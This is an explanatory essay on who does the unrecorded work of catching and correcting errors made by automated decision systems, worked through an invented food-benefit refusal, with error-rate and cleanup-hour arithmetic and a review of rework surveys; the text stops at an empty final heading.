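# Who does the cleanup work when deployed AI systems fail at scale

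## What counts as an error, a correction and cleanup work

An automated decision system is software that makes or proposes decisions about cases. Benefit agencies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a payment and how much it should be, banks to stop suspicious transactions, and online platforms to remove posts. Some apply fixed rules, while others compare databases, predict from past cases or, more recently, generate text with a large language model. All of them are sometimes wrong, and because they handle cases in bulk, one design fault can produce a very large number of wrong decisions.

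Cleanup work is all the effort, paid and unpaid, that goes into finding wrong decisions, correcting them and repairing the damage. It includes the hour a claims processor spends redoing a calculation and the afternoon a claimant spends on hold. Much of it falls to frontline workers, the employees and contractors who handle individual cases or meet the public, and it often goes unrecorded. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes staff at a passenger transport service who smoothed over automated decisions that clashed with what passengers expected, without formal recognition for the work. An organisation that counts only the errors left in its final decisions credits the system with corrections its staff made.

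### Following one claim

In an invented case, a cleaner who earns $1,200 a month applies for a monthly food benefit. The agency's system takes her wages from a payroll file that lists the same month twice, calculates her income as $2,400, finds that this is over the limit and refuses her application. The refusal is wrong, and what happens to it depends on who looks at it and when.

A reviewer may catch the error before the letter goes out. Some US states review decisions this way in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how an experienced staff member checks the caseworker's preliminary decision and sends it back if something looks wrong. A reviewer who compares the cleaner's payslip with the payroll figure will spot the doubled month, and the cleaner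 will never know that anything went wrong. Outsiders won't know either, because the state's official payment error rate excludes errors that staff fix at this stage. But the reviewer can catch only what the file shows, and would miss a second job if the cleaner had not reported it.

Suppose the letter does go out, and the cleaner rings the agency. A frontline worker who sees the doubled month can either enter an override, which is a recorded decision to set aside the system's output, or retype the wages and run the calculation again. The cleaner gets her benefit either way, but only the override leaves an entry that an auditor could later count against the system.

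If the frontline worker cannot or will not change the result, the cleaner has to work out that the decision is wrong, find out that she can object, and collect the payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Australian office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes the usual route in its guidance *Automated Decision-making* (2025). A member of staff reviews the decision internally, and the person affected can then complain to the Ombudsman or take the case to a tribunal or court. US unemployment insurance has a similar process, in which either the worker or the employer can appeal the first decision and get a hearing before an administrative law judge (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025).

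A judge who sees the payslips will probably restore the cleaner's benefit but not repair the payroll file, so the next claimant with a doubled month gets the same refusal. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that the cost-benefit test US courts apply to procedural rights handles such problems badly, because working out the logic of a computer system has a high fixed cost while the benefit builds up across many wrong decisions. She also observed that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

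Audits and courts can address the fault itself, but an audit is unlikely to examine any particular claim. The US Department of Labor checks 60 to 100 of each state's unemployment decisions a quarter, according to Ho and colleagues, so it would almost certainly not check the cleaner's. An auditor can still notice a pattern, and the agency may then owe remediation, an organised programme to find past errors, restore entitlements and pay refunds or compensation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists options ranging from suspending the decisions and remaking them one by one to waiving the consequences for everybody affected, and tells agencies to plan for this before a system goes live.

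Some errors are never corrected. If the person trying to correct a wrong refusal gives up, it stays in the records as a correct one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures by AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), classifies 152 of 695 incidents as undetected failures. Even that count includes only failures that eventually came to light, for example when an academic outside one firm found the errors after publication. Mistakes in the claimant's favour are even more likely to go uncorrected, since an overpaid person has little reason to complain and may not know about the mistake.

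### Kinds of error

The cleaner's refusal is a false positive, because the system blocked a case that had nothing wrong with it. A false negative is a case that the system should have blocked but let through, such as a claim that hides a second wage. Complaints and appeals overrepresent false positives, because false negatives usually leave nobody with a grievance.

A decision can also be correct in substance but contain a procedural error, because the agency skipped a step that the law requires. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, counts a "case and procedural error" whenever a state takes an inaccurate or procedurally incorrect action in denying, ending or suspending a household's benefits. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that a late or unclear notice counts even when the denial itself was right. In Australia,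 software kept cancelling income support after a 2022 amendment required officials to consider each person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 job seekers were affected and that quality checks missed the fault.

Published error rates can differ greatly depending on which of these errors they include. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national case and procedural error rate of 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, with South Dakota at 7.07% and Georgia at 82.30%. USDA (2026) announced a payment error rate, the better-known measure, of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. The first rate is a share of the cases in which a household lost or was refused benefits, and it counts both wrong refusals and badly explained ones. The second is a share of money. It covers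 overpayments and underpayments but not denials, according to APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), a briefing from the state agencies' association, so it would not include the cleaner's wrongful refusal.

Whether a mistake counts as an error can also depend on its size. In fiscal year 2024 the federal payment error rate for SNAP excluded any payment that differed from the correct amount by $56 or less, so a system that underpaid every household by $50 would have added nothing to the rate.

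### Rules, matching, learning and generated text

Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation.

Data matching compares sets of records, such as one body's payroll and another's benefit claims, and reports where they disagree. The Auditor General for Wales' *Code of Data Matching Practice* (2018) treats a match only as an inconsistency that somebody must investigate. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative privacy notice*, which covers the UK-wide matching exercise, also rules out assuming fraud or error until a person has examined the match. Welsh law bars auditors from using data matching powers to identify people whose behaviour suggests only that they might commit fraud in future.

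Machine learning software makes predictions of that sort by deriving a statistical model from past cases and using it to score new ones. Wisconsin's unemployment agency trained such a model on claims that staff had already decided, and used it to clear a pandemic backlog. The model either released a held-up claim for payment or left it for a person. Generative models write text. Nevada's unemployment agency has used one to gather the data on a claim and draft a recommendation, which a staff member then considers.

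Many of the best-documented failures involve fixed rules or data matching, but a fair number of the lessons from them apply to newer systems because the arrangements for correcting errors are similar. If a language model had drafted the cleaner's refusal, she would ring the same number, wait for the same internal review and appear before the same judge. Retyping the wages would still leave no record, and nobody would pay for the afternoon.

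A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer whenever the same facts come up, so investigators who understand one bad decision can search the database for the rest, and engineers can rewrite the rule. A trained model has no single line to rewrite, and its mistakes are spread across cases that may have little in common. Its error rate can also vary with the cases that come in. Ho and colleagues report weekly projected error rates between 5.5% and 26.8% over the six months Wisconsin used its model, and the state's auditors criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests. It is unclear how those rates compare with the ones federal audits find in ordinary decisions. Under Wisconsin's design, any mistake that took effect without human review was a wrongful payment, an error few recipients report.

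*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on AI, separates errors of commission in generated text, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling precedent. A checker can look up the citation but can find the missing precedent only by redoing the work, because nothing on the page points to it. Williams also argues that a judgment about one generated document does not generalise, because the document is not a sample from a known population. That is right about a single document but too strong about a stream of them. An agency that uses a tool to draft thousands of refusals can draw some at random, decide those cases afresh without looking at the drafts, and count the disagreements. This produces an error rate, though it is slow and expensive.

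### The arithmetic of released errors

The output error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's own outputs that are wrong before anyone corrects them. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that people correct before they take effect. The released error rate, *r*, is the share of all decisions that are still wrong when they take effect:

*r* = *e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 8% of its outputs are wrong.

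| | Catch rate 75% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 800 |
| Caught before taking effect | 600 | 320 |
| Released | 200 | 480 |
| Released error rate | 2% | 4.8% |

The software is identical in both columns. If an agency moved half its reviewers to other duties, its results could shift from the first column to the second, and anyone watching only the released error rate would conclude that the system had got worse. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that two systems with the same released error rate are equally accurate. A released error rate of 2% could come from a system that is wrong 8% of the time with a catch rate of 75%, or from one that is wrong 2.5% of the time with a catch rate of 20%. The first needs 600 corrections per 10,000 cases and the second needs 50.

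A catch rate of 40% is not pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. In a simulation of SNAP review, Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer who checks one part of a case finds and fixes its errors half the time, or 80% of the time when AI has flagged a real error.

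The catch rate can also change with the reliability of the software, even when the reviewers stay the same. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) uses a formula of the same form to work out how long a sensible person would spend checking, given the consequences of a missed error. In one example, a missed error takes ten hours to fix, and the best strategy misses errors in about 0.85% of all drafts, whether the software is wrong 8% of the time or 2%. The catch rate therefore falls from about 89% to about 58% as the software improves, and the gain is time saved. This is a model of an ideal checker, and real ones may not behave like it. Lijo's own test used an AI reviewer, which switched between checking nearly everything and checking little. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given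 the true rate.

The formula counts only corrections made before a decision takes effect, so *r* does not change if a judge reverses the cleaner's refusal five months later. It also ignores the errors that reviewers introduce. Williams pairs the rate at which people catch incorrect output with the rate at which they accept correct output, and the second rate is rarely 100%. If reviewers in the first column wrongly changed 1% of the 9,200 correct outputs, they would add 92 errors to the 200 released.

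Checking takes time whether or not it finds anything. Chohlas-Wood assumed ten minutes to check one part of a SNAP file. At that rate, reviewing all 10,000 decisions takes about 1,670 hours, or 2.8 hours for each of the 600 errors caught. Skipping the review only postpones the work. Lijo compares two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks it against the sources and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of it and finishes in six, which leaves the 28 minutes of work to whoever finds the mistakes.

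For any deployed system, a reader should be able to answer three questions. How often is it wrong before anyone steps in? Who corrects its errors, and at what stage, from a reviewer's check to a court case? How much work do the corrections take, counting the hours spent by the people affected as well as by staff?

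## Tracing and counting the cleanup work

No single record shows how much work goes into correcting a system's mistakes, because the work is spread across different people. A reviewer might spend ten minutes, a call handler half an hour and a claimant an afternoon. An investigator therefore has to trace the work before timing it, by listing every place where someone can correct an error and noting who does the work there, who pays for it and what record it leaves. Any stage missing from the list will be left out of the count.

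For the cleaner's refused food benefit, the list looks like this:

| Where someone can correct the refusal | Who does the work | Who pays | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the letter goes out | Reviewer, caseworker | Agency | A returned file, perhaps with a reason |
| Phone call | Call handler, cleaner | Agency or its call contractor; cleaner | A call log, and an override if the handler enters one |
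| Internal review | Second official, cleaner | Agency; cleaner | A review file |
| Hearing | Judge, agency representative, cleaner | Appeals budget; agency; cleaner | A written decision |
| Remediation | Project team, often with contractors | Agency, usually from a special budget | Project accounts |
| Nowhere | Nobody | Cleaner, who goes without the benefit | None |

The people doing the cleanup bear some burden in most of these rows, but none of the records shows how much. An agency that counts only its own payroll will also record a saving whenever work moves from staff review to hearings.

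Contractors are easy to leave out when counting who does cleanup work. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an essay on labour and AI, describes workers who spot mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits, and developers who then build those workers' knowledge into the models. According to the essay, technology designers present this kind of work as temporary, although the problems persist. A budget that treats correction as a launch cost will therefore omit what is spent on it in later years.

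It can also be hard to tell whether a person is correcting a decision at all. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) recounts a dispute over Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors detect what each customer takes and charge for it. The news site *The Information* reported that about 1,000 workers in India had manually reviewed roughly 70% of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers remotely and said that the workers were labelling data, a normal part of building AI. For a count of cleanup work, a worker whose answer changes the customer's bill is correcting an output, while one whose answer only helps to train the next version is doing development work.

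To test the list, an investigator can take twenty decisions the agency already accepts were wrong and follow each one to its end, asking everyone who handled it what they did. This tends to turn up routes that no manual mentions, such as a caseworker emailing a friend in the payments team.

### Work that leaves no record

Some of the work happens between the stages, and researchers have mostly found it by watching and interviewing workers. In *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) studied two waste-labour sites in the United States where employers had introduced AI and robots during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found frontline workers constantly calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines, and they call this patchwork, meaning the human labour that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it does.

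They distinguish three kinds of patchwork, which apply fairly well to office work. Compensating patchwork is doing the job the machine failed to do, as when a caseworker retypes the cleaner's wages. Observation patchwork is watching for breakdowns, which in a benefits agency might mean checking a queue each morning for stuck claims. Collaborative patchwork is changing the surroundings to suit the machine, for example by telling claimants to write dates in the one format the scanner can read. Of these three, an error log would record at most the retyping.

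*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) reports one of the few figures for time. Kang and Fox spent 20 months at a US airport that was testing four autonomous floor-cleaning robots, and a janitor there complained that the robots added "ten more minutes" to the routine. If that means ten minutes a shift, it is about 2% of an eight-hour day, and having to guess where the robots were seems to have annoyed the staff more. The case also shows why the question of who pays needs its own column. The manufacturer lent the robots for free and used the airport to test early software, while the janitors worked for a cleaning contractor, so their extra minutes appeared in neither the airport's budget nor the manufacturer's.

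At supermarket self-checkouts, customers do the cashier's job, and fixed checks such as weight sensors alert staff when something does not match. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers. Cashiers who supervised the machines dealt with several customers at once and spent more of their time solving problems and policing theft, while those on ordinary tills got the harder transactions because the easy ones had gone to the machines. To avoid conflict, cashiers blamed the machine or gave customers unusually generous service. The researchers recruited their first ten interviewees through a worker-rights group and an online forum for retail staff. Worried that these people might be unusually hostile to self-checkout, they recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement and noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

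The work of the drivers in *Frontstage Mediation Work* is harder to define. The paper draws on interviews with 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service run by Hyundai in which AI pools passengers into shared vehicles and keeps changing the route. It identifies four practices. Drivers watched for decisions likely to annoy passengers, absorbed the passengers' annoyance, made up explanations for routing decisions they didn't understand, and adjusted the ride with shortcuts or unofficial stops. One admitted to speeding to make up for delays. The system's logs might show a detour but not the reason for it, so a driver who was helping passengers could appear to be breaking the rules.

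But the routing was working as intended. A passenger who disliked a detour had not received a wrong decision, so the drivers' effort falls outside cleanup work as defined here. Running the system still takes that effort, so an investigator should record it under a separate heading. Counting it as cleanup would make a badly explained system look like an inaccurate one.

Hidden work also tends to fall to particular people. The Social Science Research Council published an account of Elish and Watkins's research on Sepsis Watch, an AI system that helps staff at Duke University's hospital spot sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. Rapid response nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital, including managing relations between professions of different rank.

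*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this pattern, drawing on a review of research on AI in US social work, home healthcare and school teaching and on the researchers' own fieldwork in all three. It argues that managers and developers who think little of a job's skills exclude the workers from design and judge the tool by measures that make it look good. The workers then have to use the tool and often take the blame when it disappoints. For example, when tutoring software fell short, developers and school districts often attributed this to teachers' incompetence. This lowers the workers' standing further, and the next project starts from a worse position. The argument is plausible, but the review covers only low-status occupations that the researchers already knew, so it cannot show whether things go better in a prestigious job such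 as radiology. Like the interview studies, it helps in drawing up the list of stages but provides little information on the number of hours.

### Where the blame goes

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

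Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired. She finds a similar pattern after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and raises the same concern about the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

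These famous accidents were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. The idea still matters for measurement because the recorded cause of an error determines whose error rate it raises. If the agency records the cleaner's refusal as "caseworker failed to verify income", the software's output error rate looks lower than it is. A caseworker who expects to be blamed this way also has a reason to fix the figure without reporting it.

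People also blame AI for errors it didn't make. Cashiers used the machine as a scapegoat, and in *The hidden work of making AI usable*, a survey report from Glean, which sells workplace AI, 28% of workers admitted to blaming AI for their own mistakes. So neither the agency's cause codes nor the staff's recollections are reliable on their own. An investigator has to find where the case first went wrong, which for the cleaner was the payroll file, before asking who could have noticed.

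### What moves the work from one person to another

The amount of cleanup depends on the system's errors, but who does it depends on staffing, deadlines, discretion and how hard it is to complain.

The workload does not shrink when staff numbers fall. At the airport, pandemic furloughs cut the janitorial staff from 79 to about ten, and those working there later told Kang and Fox that each had taken on two or three extra tasks. Some of these tasks came from missing colleagues and some from the robots, and it would have been hard to tell which. In an office, the unfinished work builds up as a backlog, and people wait longer for their cases to be handled.

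According to Glean, people lower their standards when the volume of AI output grows but the time for review doesn't. In its survey, 12% of workers said they knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong. What managers measure also seems to matter. Where organisations tracked only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to passing on work they had not properly checked or understood, or to similar lapses, compared with 64% where organisations also tracked quality. This is a correlation, and organisations that measure quality probably differ in other ways.

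The first person to see an error can fix it only if they have the authority to. A self-checkout machine may not let a customer remove a mis-scanned item without an employee's permission, but the employee can give it on the spot. A call handler who can see the cleaner's doubled month but has no authority to change the result can only pass her on, and the agency then pays for two conversations instead of one.

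The difficulty of complaining is the best-studied of the four. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For the cleaner, the learning cost is finding out why the agency refused her and that she can object. The compliance cost is collecting payslips, filling in forms and waiting on the phone, and the psychological cost is the stress and stigma of proving that she is not hiding income. Only the compliance cost is easy to measure in hours.

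Small frictions can change what people do. Herd and Moynihan describe an experiment in which helping families complete the US federal student aid form raised college enrolment by 29%. The difficulty of an appeal form probably also affects how many wrong refusals people challenge. The same procedure is harder to get through for people with less education, money or help.

One remedy Herd and Moynihan suggest is for the state to do the work itself, for example by having officials look up a person's citizenship in government databases instead of demanding documents. The agency in the cleaner's case did this with its payroll file, and most applicants no longer had to send in payslips. But the few whose records were wrong were refused and had to do that work all at once. An estimate of the time data matching saves the public should subtract the hours those people spent.

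### Adding up the hours

The total has three parts: checking every output, fixing the errors caught early, and fixing the errors caught late. With *N* decisions, and the output error rate *e* and catch rate *c* as before,

*H* = *N*[*k* + *eca* + *e*(1 − *c*)*sb*]

Here *k* is the time to check one output, *a* is the time to fix an error before the decision takes effect, and *b* is the time to fix one afterwards. The share of released errors that someone challenges and gets corrected is *s*.

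Suppose again that a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 8% of them wrong. All the figures here are invented. A full check takes ten minutes and catches 75% of the errors, while a hurried five-minute check catches 40%. Fixing an error early takes half an hour, but fixing one late takes six hours of staff time and ten hours of the claimant's. In the first two columns, claimants successfully challenge half the released errors. In the last column, a harder complaints process cuts this to a quarter.

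| Hours | Full check | Hurried check | Hurried check, harder to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 1,667 | 833 | 833 |
| Fixing errors early | 300 | 160 | 160 |
| Staff time on late errors | 600 | 1,440 | 720 |
| **All staff time** | 2,567 | 2,433 | 1,713 |
| Claimants' time | 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| **All hours** | 3,567 | 4,833 | 2,913 |
| Errors never corrected | 100 | 240 | 360 |

The hurried check saves the agency about 130 hours of staff time but takes 1,400 more hours of claimants' time. On payroll alone, a manager would be right to choose it. The full check takes staff an extra 833 hours and catches 280 more errors, or about three hours for each. If released, each of those errors would have taken staff three hours on average, since only half come back, and fixing it early still takes half an hour. The agency therefore uses slightly more staff time on each extra catch than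 it saves. With claimants' time included, each catch saves seven and a half hours, so the full check is clearly worthwhile.

The last column has the lowest total because people gave up, and it is the worst outcome for claimants as a group. A count of cleanup hours therefore means little without an estimate of the errors that nobody corrected. An agency is least likely to have records of the two terms that most affect the result, *s* and the claimant's part of *b*.

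The formula leaves out calls about correct decisions, errors that reviewers introduce, and the setup costs of a remediation programme, which don't depend on the number of cases. An hour of a judge's time costs more than an hour of a call handler's, so anyone converting the total into money should price each row separately.

### Timing the work

Each way of measuring the time misses something different, and it is usually best to combine two.

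System logs are easy to collect and cover every user, but they record activity in only one program. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 authors wrote a climate report with an AI tool. The logged time totaled 46 hours and 33 minutes across 104 versions, or roughly three and a half hours per author. The clock stopped after 15 minutes without activity, so shorter idle spells counted as work, while proofreading away from the tool did not. The total also covers all the writing and curating, and the log could not separate the time the authors spent correcting the AI from the time they spent on their own ideas.

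Call volumes are often the best evidence of cleanup work that has reached the public. Multiplying the number of extra calls by the average handling time gives the staff hours, and adding hold time gives part of the callers' hours. Phone records don't show whether the decision behind a call was wrong, so an investigator needs a baseline from before the AI system went live or a random sample of calls sorted by reason. People who hang up or never call are missing from counts of completed calls.

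Workers can keep a diary, noting each correction as they make it, which captures small interruptions they would forget by the end of the week. But a diary adds to their workload, so few people will keep one for long, and one kept during a quiet fortnight will understate the usual amount of cleanup. Observation doesn't rely on workers' memory, but it covers few people. Kang and Fox, for example, shadowed managers and supervisors for two to four hours at a time. Surveys are quick and reach thousands of workers, but they depend entirely on what respondents remember and how they understand the question.

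Controlled trials give the cleanest comparison, since researchers time the same kind of task with and without the tool. Lijo cites one by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. Current tools are much more capable than those of early 2025, so the figure is out of date. Lijo also points out a lasting limitation of the design, which is that timing stops when the task ends, so it leaves out the work of people outside the study who deal with mistakes found later.

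Lijo's model quantifies the blind spot. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find an existing error, and suppose that a worker thinks the AI is *m* times more reliable than it is. The worker checks less and appears to save *κ* ln *m* minutes. The extra errors that get through take *κ*(*m* − 1) minutes to repair later, so the net loss is *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes. If errors take five minutes to find and the worker overrates the AI tenfold, the measured saving is about 11.5 minutes and the later repairs take 45. The model assumes that the worker still does some checking and that a sensible checker weighs later repair time correctly, so it shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its exact size.

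### What the rework surveys measured

Most of the published figures on cleanup time come from surveys of office workers who use generative AI. All are self-reported, and most come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem. They also cover documents, data and code, and include little about systems that decide cases in bulk.

*Beyond Productivity* (2026), from Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, has the best-known figure. It estimates that rework cancels out about 37% of the time AI saves. In November 2025, the survey firm Hanover Research questioned 3,200 leaders and employees online, all at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them and how much time they spent fixing poor AI output *received from others*. Workday took the midpoints of the ranges they ticked and divided the total time spent fixing by the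 total time saved. This comparison is reasonable across a whole workforce, because some people save time by leaving errors for others to fix. But it leaves out the time people spend correcting their own AI drafts, unless they had already deducted it from the savings they reported.

*Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 business users by the automation company Zapier. Respondents spent an average of about 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, though 92% said that AI made them more productive. Workers trained by their employer spent about five hours a week on cleanup, compared with about two for untrained workers. Teams with a formal review process spent about five hours, compared with three for teams without one. Trained workers probably use AI more and for harder tasks, and it is unlikely that training makes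 the output worse. Reviewers also find errors that other teams miss, so a low number of cleanup hours may mean only that errors are going unnoticed.

Glean surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They reported saving about 11 hours a week through AI and spending 6.4 hours making it usable. They spent 2.3 of those 6.4 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 supervising its output and 1.7 debugging mistakes. Only the last two resemble cleanup work, and they total 3.9 hours. Glean acknowledges that some of this checking is part of using AI responsibly. Subtracting 6.4 from 11 could also understate the net time saved, because some workers may have already reported a net saving.

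BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 US desk workers, describing workslop without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Some 40% had received it in the past month, and each instance took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates that this time costs $186 a month per affected employee, and about $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

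That calculation counts the full two hours as a loss. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the accountancy magazine AB that an instance took only about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender had not used AI. Poor work from colleagues takes time to deal with even when they don't use AI. If the extra 20 minutes is the right measure, AI accounts for about a sixth of the cost, or roughly $1.5 million of the $9 million.

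*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, includes a separate question about handling other people's output. Of 299 technical staff who answered, 55% said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. The usual question about time saved did not cover those hours. When 67 respondents described how they had lost time with their own tools, about half mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking it, but 24% mentioned problems unrelated to the model's accuracy, such as setup and outages.

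The surveys report 1.6 hours spent on colleagues' material in one group of engineers, 3.9 hours on supervising and debugging in Glean's sample, and 4.5 hours on revising output in Zapier's. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the surveys asked different questions, but they make it hard to believe that the work is negligible. None of the surveys reports how many errors remained afterward.

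### The case for leaving exceptions to staff

A defender of these systems could accept all of this and still argue that the design is sound. No software handles every case, and automating the rarest ones may cost more than having people deal with them. If the software handles routine cases and people handle the exceptions, people will seem to spend their days on the software's failures even as the total amount of work falls.

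Herd and Moynihan describe ReadyReturn, a California pilot that began in 2005, in which the state filled in tax returns from data it already held. Users rated it highly for saving time and money, and the returns had few errors and were vastly cheaper to process than paper ones. Herd and Moynihan estimate that the federal tax agency could calculate the bill in advance for about 40% of taxpayers, who would check it and either accept it or file in the usual way. They cite an estimate that this would save 225 million hours. ReadyReturn was small, though, usually with fewer than 100,000 users a year, and those users had chosen to take part. Most respondents to the vendor surveys also reported a net gain.

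The argument depends mainly on whether the system can tell which cases are the exceptions. In the invented example, if the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 cases as doubtful, staff check only those, and they find all 600 of the 800 errors that the marked cases contain, the catch rate is still 75%. Checking takes 167 hours instead of 1,667, the total for staff and claimants falls from 3,567 hours to about 2,070, and nobody is worse off. If the marks are no better than chance, the 1,000 cases contain only 80 errors and the total rises to nearly 6,000 hours. Staff time would be about 2,370 hours, still less than under the full check, so the agency would save on payroll even though the warning signal did not work. Such a signal would miss errors like the cleaner's refusal, because nothing about a monthly income of $2,400 looks doubtful.

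Waiting time needs to be measured separately from handling time because it can rise even when the average handling time falls. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow through its review times, the errors that survive review and the rework they cause, and recommends that researchers report the full spread of handling times as well as the average. If one clerk receives five cases an hour, arriving at random, and each takes ten minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 25 minutes. If software then cuts nine cases in ten to two minutes but the tenth takes an hour, the average handling time falls by 22% to 7.8 minutes. The average wait rises to about 43 minutes, because everybody behind an hour-long case waits for it to finish. A second clerk who took only the hour-long cases would remove most of the wait for everyone else, but the agency would have to spend some of the saving on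 that clerk's salary.

The staff who handle the exceptions also have a harder job. After self-checkout arrived, cashiers on the ordinary tills handled fewer simple transactions, so a manager who judged them by their old speed would conclude that they had slowed down. According to Moradi and colleagues, several large US retailers, including Target and Walmart, have since cut back on self-checkout, often citing theft and losses. A shop can see those losses in its stock records, whereas the extra effort at the tills was found through interviews.

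## Estimating the error rate that corrections hide

The formula for cleanup hours requires the output error rate and the catch rate, but an agency's ordinary records contain neither. They usually contain the errors left in final decisions, complaints, and the results of whichever cases staff reviewed. Each gives a misleading figure for how often the software itself is wrong.

### What the usual counts miss

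The released error rate leaves out the errors that staff corrected, so it doesn't put a maximum on the output error rate. It does give a minimum, as long as reviewers add few errors of their own.

Complaints cover only the errors that someone noticed and cared enough to pursue. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how much this leaves out in ordinary chatbot use. They labeled 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 using a later AI model, which found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

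Several things limit how widely the 79% applies. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The failures also include answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant, a looser standard of error than a wrong benefit decision. The chatbots were also old. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, although most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Somebody who loses a food benefit has far more reason to object than somebody who gets a poor answer from a free chatbot. The figure is probably a better guide to errors that do the user little harm or that the user cannot recognise. Reversal rates on appeal, which online platforms publish for removed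 posts, are also limited because they cover only the decisions that somebody contested.

Reviewed cases, by contrast, mislead because of how staff choose them. Checking only some cases for errors, and choosing them unevenly, causes a distortion called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

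The same thing happens in the earlier example of an agency whose staff check only the outputs that the software marks as doubtful:

| | Marked doubtful | Not marked | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs that staff know about | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Dividing the known errors by the cases reviewed gives an error rate of 60%, and dividing them by all cases gives 6%, but the true rate is 8%. The marking also appears to have caught every error, because all the known errors were in marked cases, but it caught only 75% of all errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the equivalent result in medicine: confirming only the positive results overstates a test's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and understates its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). *Integration of AI-driven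 ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of research on thyroid lumps, found verification bias to be the most frequent bias in the studies it covered, because laboratories generally confirmed the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. According to the review, the reported performance of AI models trained and tested on patients who had that surgery is likely to be overstated.

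The remedy is to check a random sample of the unmarked cases and scale up the result, but this works badly when the sample is small. If the agency checks 300 of the 9,000 unmarked outputs, it should find about seven errors, which scales up to 210. But nearly one sample in five would, by chance, contain three or fewer errors, or eleven or more. Three errors would imply that the marking catches 87% of wrong outputs, and eleven would imply 65%. The prostate paper likewise concludes from simulations that the standard statistical corrections are inadequate when the checkers find few missed cases.

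### Outcomes that nobody can observe

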